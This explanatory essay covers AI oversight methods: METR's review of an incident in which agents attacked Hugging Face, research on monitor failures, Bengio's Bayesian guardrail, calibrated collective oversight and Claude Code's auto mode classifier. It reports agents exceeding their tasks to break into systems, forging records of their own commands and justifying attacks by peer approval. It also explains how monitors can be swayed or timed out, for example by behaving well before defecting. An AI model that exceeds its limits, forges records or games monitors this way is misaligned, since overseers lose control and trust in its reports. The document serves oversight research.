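One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had faked the records of their own commands. Follow-up work uncovered this, and a dedicated search then found it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but nobody had that much time.

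The effect of such errors depends on how common the behaviour is. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of the AI searches, and a few dozen wrong verdicts would still leave more than half of the board's roughly 1,200 agents taking part. By contrast, the search for agents that considered alerting a human returned only ten hits, of which three to six were real. Its precision was therefore between 30% and 60%, and people had to check the hits before the result meant anything. (None of those agents went on to alert anyone.)

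A more systematic error was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, and had described the change as routine diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, saying that the attacker had the board's approval and might have believed it had the code owner's too.

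"The board" here meant the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job. People had asked for the second opinion as a check, but it made the account less accurate.

Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analysis agent was deliberately lying, but they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them elsewhere. About 5% of the attacking agents were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were an unreleased research model. The researchers could not rule out more skilful forgeries in the transcripts either, though all the faked commands they found were small, obvious tests. Their searches found only rare and weak attempts to deceive people, but they might have missed a few serious ones.

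### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The researchers could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

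These limits excluded some important events. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents later broke into the company's own research systems, and OpenAI discovered the break-in on 19 July. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier message board, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. An outside account of why that warning went no further would have been useful.

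Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to examining a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had refused any requests for data. He noted that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website, and he called for mandatory independent audits. Common Dreams reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, have proposed a new federal agency to investigate AI companies.

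Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they reported gaps in the data. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine of its researchers while its own investigation was still under way. METR had already been urging companies to open serious incidents to independent researchers, as The Decoder reported in July.

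The three researchers also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. This concern influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their visits set a better precedent for access than for independence, because OpenAI chose what they could see and could remove material from the report. Broader access would have let them answer more questions, but it would also have added to a collection of records already too large to read.

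### Whether a ranking would put the worst transcripts first

With so little time, an obvious approach is to give every transcript a risk score and have people read the highest-scoring ones first. METR tested such scores in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), where a monitor gave each transcript a number from 0 to 1 and the researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

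A ranking is useful only if the worst transcripts score highly. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, then justified it anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A scorer that found such reasons convincing would give low scores to the transcripts with the most persuasive justifications, and people would never read them. Wijk and colleagues saw this kind of sympathy in written accounts, but did not measure whether it also lowered the 1-to-5 ratings.

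*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, which here means cheating on a test to get a better score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Catching nearly every case of sandbagging would have meant many more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not where people need to find every instance.

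Such an estimate has to correct for the auditor's mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) identifies the standard correction as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the auditor flags a share q of all transcripts, with miss rate m and false alarm rate f, the base rate is

b = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose an auditor with a 5% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate flags 8% of transcripts. Correcting for those error rates gives an estimate that 4% of the transcripts are bad. If the auditor misses 60% of bad transcripts in this collection, the estimate should be 8.6%. The correction therefore requires a miss rate measured on similar transcripts.

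Length alone can make monitors miss many more dangerous actions. In *Classifier context rot*, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. Reminding the monitors what to look for helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. Checking more often also helped, because each check then came sooner after the dangerous action. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that two of seven monitors went from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this.

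*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed et al., 2026) found that in a simulated bank-transfer task, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones once the text exceeded 30,000 tokens. The cause was length rather than persuasive reasoning. A reviewer who started with the highest scores would still have read harmless transcripts first. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were more than 30 times the 30,000-token threshold, although GPT-5.6 Sol read them in sections.

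### Hiding the agent's reasoning

If an agent's reasoning can sway the scorer, one remedy is to show the scorer only the agent's actions, much as Anthropic does in its coding tool, Claude Code. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) provides some support for this. A small monitor caught some rule violations when it saw only a model's answer, but missed them when it also saw the reasoning. Such cases increased during training, as the model rationalised more. The reasoning misled a larger monitor in at most 2 of 60 cases, so using a more capable monitor may be another solution, though it would cost more to run.

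Sometimes, though, the reasoning is the only evidence. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), access to agents' reasoning helped monitors catch those that wrote down a hidden aim but gave no sign of it in their actions. The Hugging Face incident is an even stronger warning against reading only the actions, because the agents there faked records of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning.

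Actions can also mislead when nobody has forged them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell agents that had completed a task from agents that only appeared to. No judge had an AUROC above 0.65, even with a full description of the task. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a random bad transcript a worse score than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges tended to take a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success.

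A developer could score each transcript with and without the reasoning, and have a person read those where the reasoning changed the score by a wide margin. These studies did not test this way of choosing what people read.

### Using different readers

A second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes, as with the voting judges in recursive reward modelling. The best evidence for this concerns monitors that judge their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate an action as safer when the conversation shows it as their own earlier action. In one setting, a monitor became five times more likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Judging the action in a new conversation reduced the bias, and telling the model that it had written the code did not bring the bias back.

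This probably doesn't explain the charitable accounts at OpenAI, because the analysis agents were reading about other agents, most of which ran on a different model. There is still little evidence that another company's model would have been stricter. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred text from similar models, while Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models audit others from the same company fairly. In their study, two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

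Adding readers in sequence can also make monitoring worse if each reader can dismiss concerns raised by the previous one. The research organisation GovAI describes this risk in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person.

### Random samples alongside the ranking

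The investigation provides good evidence for random sampling. On their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much this selection left out, they took 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the source of each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the source of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

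OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. In a new random sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent linked 99 to an agent in the enlarged collection. The researchers discovered the faked commands only after receiving these transcripts.

The search for signs of a break-in had worked like a crude risk score, and it had missed most of the attack. The random sample revealed this without requiring anyone to know what was missing. Its results were also less likely to be skewed by a reader who interpreted messages charitably, because who wrote a message is a question of fact. But the sample covered only the main message board, so it provided no evidence about messages that agents exchanged elsewhere.

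A small sample was enough because the gap was so large. Suppose a scorer ranks 1,000 transcripts, and people read the top 50 and a random 50 from the rest.

| Serious transcripts among the 950 ranked lower | Chance that the random 50 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 95 | over 99% |

The random sample would almost certainly reveal a scorer that misses many serious cases, but probably not one that misses only a handful. People would have to read about 430 of the 950 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five.

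Even 50 records would be too many to read if they were as long as the ones at OpenAI, which Albergotti estimated at seven or eight novels each. People can sample single messages or short passages instead, but they will need some of the surrounding text to understand what they sample.

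## Two risk estimates with mathematical guarantees: the Bayesian guardrail and calibrated collective oversight

The ratings that guided the investigation at OpenAI had no guarantee about how many serious entries they would miss. Two research designs are meant to provide guarantees for runtime decisions. The Bayesian guardrail calculates an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action will do harm, and blocks the action if the limit is too high. Calibrated collective oversight adjusts how cautious an agent is so that its average rate of harm stays close to a level the operator chooses.

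### Many theories, each with its own estimate of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from the problem that the risk of an action depends on facts nobody knows for certain. Their guardrail therefore keeps a collection of theories about how the world works. Each theory has a weight, which represents how plausible it is, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, the guardrail updates them by Bayes' rule:

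new weight ∝ old weight × probability the theory gave to the observation

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the guardrail rescales the new weights so that they add up to 1 again. The update shifts weight from theories that predicted the data poorly to those that predicted it well.

Each theory also gives a probability of harm for the action under consideration. The guardrail acts on the highest of these probabilities among the theories that are still plausible, because a weighted average could be low even when the correct theory predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority in expecting harm, a vote will approve a harmful action. Following the most worried member is safe whoever turns out to be right. Some members deserve less trust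 than others, so the guardrail excludes theories that are no longer plausible.

Suppose an agent proposes to empty a folder on a company's server. According to theory A, nothing uses the folder, and emptying it has a 0.1% chance of doing harm. According to theory B, an important program opens the folder on half of all days, at random, and emptying it has a 50% chance of doing harm. The company initially gives A a weight of 80% and B a weight of 20%. It ignores theories whose weight is below 1% and blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5%. B's weight relative to A's halves each day that no program opens the folder.

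| Days without activity | Weight of A | Weight of B | Average risk | Highest risk among plausible theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 10.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A guardrail using the average would let the agent empty the folder after two quiet days, while the cautious guardrail would require five. If B is true, there is a 25% chance of two quiet days in a row and a 3% chance of five. If A is true, the extra caution delays the agent by three days.

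### The bound and what it assumes

In the formal version, the guardrail ranks the theories by weight. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a share c of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let p be the starting weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the operator accepts. If c is smaller than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

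true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the plausible theories

This holds for all actions and at all times at once, even if the agent's earlier actions affect what it observes later.

The proof relies on the true theory rarely losing much weight. Unlucky data can count against it, but the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If 1 divided by the true theory's weight were the price of a share, holding the share would never make money on average. The chance of the price ever rising twentyfold is therefore at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, buying the share and waiting for that rise would be profitable. In the folder example, B's starting weight is 20% and the cutoff is 1%, so if B is true, the chance of discarding it is at most 5%, and the actual chance is 3%.

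The main assumption is that the true theory is in the collection and starts with some weight. In the paper's example of what can happen otherwise, a coin is fair, but one theory holds that it lands heads 70% of the time and the other holds that it lands heads 30% of the time. The weights keep swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. The folder example may have a similar problem. If an accounting program opens the folder once every three months, neither A nor B is true, and the guardrail will probably let the agent empty it after five quiet days.

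The right cutoff also depends on the starting weight of the true theory, which nobody knows. A developer who spread the weight evenly over a million theories and accepted a 5% chance of failure would need a cutoff below 0.000005%. Many far-fetched theories would then count as plausible, and some of them would probably make almost any useful action look dangerous. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem. Another open problem is that a real system would have to approximate the weights with a neural network, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

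The cautious rule has one clear advantage over averaging when an agent might tamper with evidence. One theory might define harm as something bad happening, while a rival defines it as the company's records showing something bad. No observation favours either theory while the records are accurate, but once an agent falsifies them, the data will favour the wrong one. A low enough cutoff keeps both theories under consideration until then, so the guardrail can block the first attempt if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

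### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem, a standard exercise modeled on slot machines. An agent could pull any of ten levers, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features paid. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all theories started with equal weight. Payouts also varied at random. If a payout exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the agent's pursuit of high payouts conflicted with safety. Each episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes.

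With a cutoff close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a cutoff close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With cutoffs in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, sometimes with the reverse.

Each theory started with a weight of about 0.1%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for cutoffs above 0.1%, which make up most of that range. A 95% guarantee requires a cutoff below 0.005%. The guardrail blocks nearly everything at such low cutoffs. The experiment therefore illustrates how much the guarantee restricts the agent, but it doesn't show that the cautious rule works better than averaging when the agent still has to get something done.

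The researchers also gave one guardrail the true theory. When it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%, explosions were still common. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

Keeping the risk for the whole episode at 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per pull. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks quantities that build up over a whole task, such as the number of actions that change something. Its thresholds are based on past harmless runs, and it has no comparable theorem.

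### Scientist AI and what LawZero has built

A powerful AI system used to estimate risks might have its own goals and deliberately understate the risks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI" to avoid this. It would explain and predict events without pursuing goals, and its training objective would not depend on interactions with the real world. One planned use is as a guardrail for untrusted agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says the guardrail would reject proposed actions that are likely to cause harm.

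Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build this system, as Booth reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025). LawZero has received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

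*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), a formal safety argument, is LawZero's most detailed account of the design. It concerns the predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities. The training data would separate facts from claims. If an article calls a drug safe, the data would record that its author wrote this, and the predictor would have to estimate separately the probability that the drug is safe. Training would reward the predictor only for how well its answers fit a fixed set of data, never for their effects on the world.

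The central result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that R and C are both small but have not measured them, so these figures are only illustrative. They expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and C to be small because nothing in training rewards that pattern.

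This result addresses hidden goals, but not the main assumption behind the 2024 bound. It measures safety against what the data support, so if the data don't reveal a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will miss it. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

The 2026 guardrail also differs from the one in the bandit experiment. It estimates how much an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The predictor's estimate is a weighted average over theories, with a safety margin for errors in the calculation, whereas the bandit guardrail used the highest estimate from any plausible theory. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes how a guardrail could restore some of that caution by using a range of probabilities.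 The guardrail would act on the upper end of the range and could release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision. In the folder example, a range from 0.1% to 50% would be a good reason to ask a person.

LawZero has published theory and plans, but not yet a guardrail that others can test. Its safety argument specifies what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. In November 2026, LawZero's research page still described guardrails as something it expects Scientist AI to provide. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions the plan itself, since a guardrail as intelligent as the agent it checks could presumably do the agent's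 work.

Agents may also misuse an accurate estimate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. A forecasting tool gave the agent's planned action a risk score of 0 but advised it to find a safer action. The agent took the score to mean it had met all the conditions for filing the dispute, and went ahead with its original plan. The forecast of no harm did not show that those conditions were met, so the operator would need to check them separately.

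### Penalising distance from a safe default

Collective oversight doesn't need a theory of the world. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have an agent propose several actions and give each a utility, a number for how useful the agent considers it. One of the options is a safe default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Several overseers, usually weaker models, then score every option. The penalty for an action is the total distance between its scores and the default's:

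penalty = |q₁(action) − q₁(default)| + … + |qₙ(action) − qₙ(default)|

Here q₁ is the first overseer's score and n is the number of overseers. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

utility − λ × penalty

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the overseers' concerns count. Suppose a coding agent can submit an extensive patch, a modest patch or a minimal one, which is the default. Three overseers give the minimal patch safety scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. They give the extensive patch 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, so its penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8.

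| | Utility | Penalty | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive patch | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.9** | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Modest patch | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.4** | 0.2 |
| Minimal patch (default) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.3** |

The agent ignores the overseers when λ is 0, compromises when it is 1 and falls back on the default when it is 2.

Overman and Bayati adapted the penalty from attainable utility preservation, an earlier method for discouraging side effects. The overseers don't have to agree on the best action, as long as their scores change when an action differs from the default in a way that matters. Oddly, an action they consider safer than the default receives the same penalty as one they consider less safe by the same amount.

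### How the average loss stays near its target

Nobody knows the right value of λ in advance, so the system adjusts it after every step. Someone observes the loss, a number from 0 for no harm to 1 for a full violation, and the update is

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The operator chooses α (alpha), the average loss to tolerate, and η (eta), which scales the adjustments to λ. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore cancels out 19 harmless steps, so the increases and decreases balance when one step in 20, or 5%, is a violation.

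The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

final λ − initial λ = η × (total loss − α × T)

Dividing both sides by η × T gives

average loss − α = (final λ − initial λ) / (η × T)

This equation holds however good or bad the overseers are. If λ has a fixed upper limit, then the right-hand side has an upper limit that shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the long-run average loss can't stay above α.

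To show that λ has such a ceiling, Overman and Bayati assume that the default never causes any loss and that every other action has a penalty above zero. There is then some level L at which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility and the agent always takes the default. In the example of the patches, L is 1.5. Whenever λ is at L or higher, the loss is zero and λ falls. A single step can raise λ by at most η, so it never gets above L + η, provided it starts no higher than that. The result is

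average loss ≤ α + ((L − initial λ) / η + 1) / T

The bound holds whatever situations the agent meets, even if an adversary picks them, but it can take many steps to become useful. With L = 1.5, an initial λ of 0 and the same α and η as before, the limit on the average loss is 21% after 100 steps, 6.6% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. In the worst case, the agent commits 16 violations in a row before λ is high enough to stop it. Starting with a high λ avoids this, but the agent then does less useful work early on.

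The method works only if the penalty for harmful actions is above zero. If all the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the default, no value of λ will stop it. Each violation will then raise λ, which suppresses other, harmless actions while the harmful one continues. Overseers that are copies of one model may well share such a blind spot.

### A saboteur among the patches

Overman and Bayati's first main experiment used 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests with tests for the fixes. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with varying amounts of working time. Utility depended only on working time, and the patch with the least served as the default. In half the cases, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to insert a security vulnerability into the patch it worked on longest. The overseers were ten instances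 of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Each saw the patch and four random files from the project and had no information about which vulnerabilities to expect.

The last column in the table below is a simple calculation of the expected share of issues solved by choosing randomly between the longest and shortest efforts, with no overseers, at the same rate of vulnerable patches.

| | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved | Solved by a random choice |
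|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of vulnerable patches stayed close to the target or below it, consistent with the theorem. Because λ was not allowed to fall below zero here, the equation for the average loss becomes an upper limit. But the tradeoff was poor. With a target of 5%, the system solved about seven more issues than the default would have, but it accepted 15 patches with deliberate vulnerabilities.

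The overseers also contributed little. Using their scores, the agent solved at most about four more issues out of 300 than expected with the random choice, which could easily be chance. Meeting the target is therefore no evidence that the overseers recognised the vulnerabilities. When they are poor at telling harmful actions from the default, λ rises until the agent takes the default more often. In a repeat with GPT-5.4 as the agent and a target of 5%, the rate was 7.1% even with a single overseer and 4.7% with ten.

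This caution can mean losing a lot of work. In an earlier version of the experiment, five overseers each checked for a particular kind of problem, such as dangerous code or unnecessary changes. At a target of 5%, the system blocked 79% of the vulnerable patches, but it fell back on the default for 66% of all issues.

The stronger evidence for the method comes from a test in which the share of issues with a sabotaged patch rose from 20% to 80% after 100 issues and dropped back after another 100. With a target of 5%, collective oversight let through 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8% in the three periods. A majority vote whose threshold the researchers refitted at each step let through 8.8%, 18.2% and 4.6%. An adjustable λ is useful when an operator can't predict how often an agent will try something harmful.

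### Ethical violations in text games

The other main experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often gain by behaving badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, and five instances of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the option with the fewest ethical violations. Loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum, so unavoidable violations didn't count. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

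| | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% cut violations by about two fifths without reducing the reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth. Both games ended slightly above the 5% target, and Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the starting effect to wear off.

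### When nobody observes the loss

In both experiments, the system received the loss after every step. In the coding test, the researchers knew which patches they had asked the agent to sabotage. In the games, a separate call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, so any violation it missed would appear in neither the loss nor the results. An operator supervising work that nobody can verify has no such source for the loss.

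The guarantee can tolerate some imperfections. If losses arrive up to D steps late, the limit on the average rises by D/T. A delay of 50 steps adds five percentage points after 1,000 steps but only half a point after 10,000. Random errors that cancel out also matter less over time. Consistent errors do not fade, and these are the kind to expect when violations are hard to see. If observers miss a share m of the violations, whatever their type, then

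true average loss = observed average loss / (1 − m)

If the target violation rate is 5%, observers who miss 40% of violations allow a true rate of 8.3%, and observers who miss 90% allow 50%. In one part of Wen's experiment on misleading answers, people approved 65% of the wrong answers after the model was trained. With observers like these, a system that appeared to meet the 5% target could have a true violation rate of 14%.

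If nobody can check the agent's work, violations go unnoticed and every step counts as harmless, so λ keeps falling and the agent becomes less cautious. An operator could reduce this problem by leaving λ unchanged after actions whose outcome is unknown, but the guarantee would then cover only the checked actions.

The Bayesian guardrail can draw on earlier data, so it doesn't need to see the outcome of each action. But those data must contain information about harm, and the 2024 paper leaves producing that information to future work. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) also doesn't need the true outcome at every step, because it treats risk as a hidden quantity that a statistical model infers from a system's behaviour. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that using the ratings still requires somebody to define or calibrate harm and decide how much risk is acceptable.

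### Limiting an average and preventing one disaster

A limit on average loss still allows a catastrophe. At a 5% target, an agent that takes 10,000 actions may commit about 500 full violations, and the guarantee doesn't restrict what they are. The loss for one step can't exceed 1, so wiping a customer database counts no more than any other full violation. An operator could give lesser harms a smaller loss or lower the target, but even a 0.01% target permits one full violation in 10,000 steps. λ also rises only after somebody has observed the harm, which is too late if the first violation is irreversible.

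A good record even makes the agent less cautious. With the settings used earlier, 200 harmless steps reduce λ from 1 to 0, at which point the overseers no longer influence the agent's actions. An agent could exploit this by behaving well for 200 steps and then doing something very harmful. Without the floor at zero, λ could become negative, and the system would favour the actions its overseers found most unusual. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

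The Bayesian guardrail suits such cases better in principle, because it estimates the harm before the action and could block the first disaster. But its limit applies to each action separately, and small risks add up, as in the bandit experiment. The company in the earlier example, whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, would need a limit of about one in ten million per action to keep the chance of a disaster below 1% a day. If every action carried that much risk, a disaster would happen about once in 100 days. The company couldn't learn from experience whether its estimates were accurate without letting some disasters happen.

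## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier compared with human approval

Auto mode decides which actions Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may take without a person's approval. It offers no mathematical guarantee, but Anthropic has measured how often it fails and compared it with human approval.

### What users did with permission prompts

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Originally, it asked the user for permission before each edit or command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples of what these permission prompts were meant to prevent. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database.

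Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time.

The 97% figure is consistent with careful review, since a careful reviewer would approve about 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they see a danger. Still, the 39% figure shows that users read plans. A plan comes once per task and explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while prompts for single commands can come hundreds of times a day and are often hard to understand without context.

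Users' settings are clearer evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users allow every action in about 20% of sessions and experienced users give the agent more freedom.

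Few people have time to read more closely. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with the following procedure:

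1. **Allowed actions.** Claude Code can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers normally keep a history of those files and can undo changes. Narrow rules written by the user still apply, but auto mode suspends the very broad ones.
2. **A fast first check.** Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a separate AI model. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
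3. **A slower second check.** If the first check flags the action, the same model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.
4. **A block.** The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to a person. If the agent is running with no person present, the program stops.

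The classifier gives a verdict rather than a probability, so the wording of its instructions, not a numerical threshold, determines how strict it is. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging or sending internal data to an outside service. Users can add rules and list the services they trust.

The fourth step greatly reduces the work that false alarms create. At the hypothetical company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would produce about 400 false alarms a day. A person who spent three minutes reading each one would need 20 hours. In auto mode, the agent usually just makes another attempt after a false alarm, and nobody has to read it. A developer can therefore tolerate more false alarms than if each one went to a person.

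### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not what the agent writes about them. Anthropic removes this text so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. The AI readers in METR's investigation at OpenAI accepted excuses like this.

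The classifier also doesn't see the results of earlier actions, such as the contents of a web page the agent has opened. These results can contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted by an attacker to take control of the agent. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different information. The classifier did worse on a test set of dangerous actions when it also saw the agent's explanations and the results. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

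Without the results, the classifier can't check where the agent got some of its information. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

### What the second check gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

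| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

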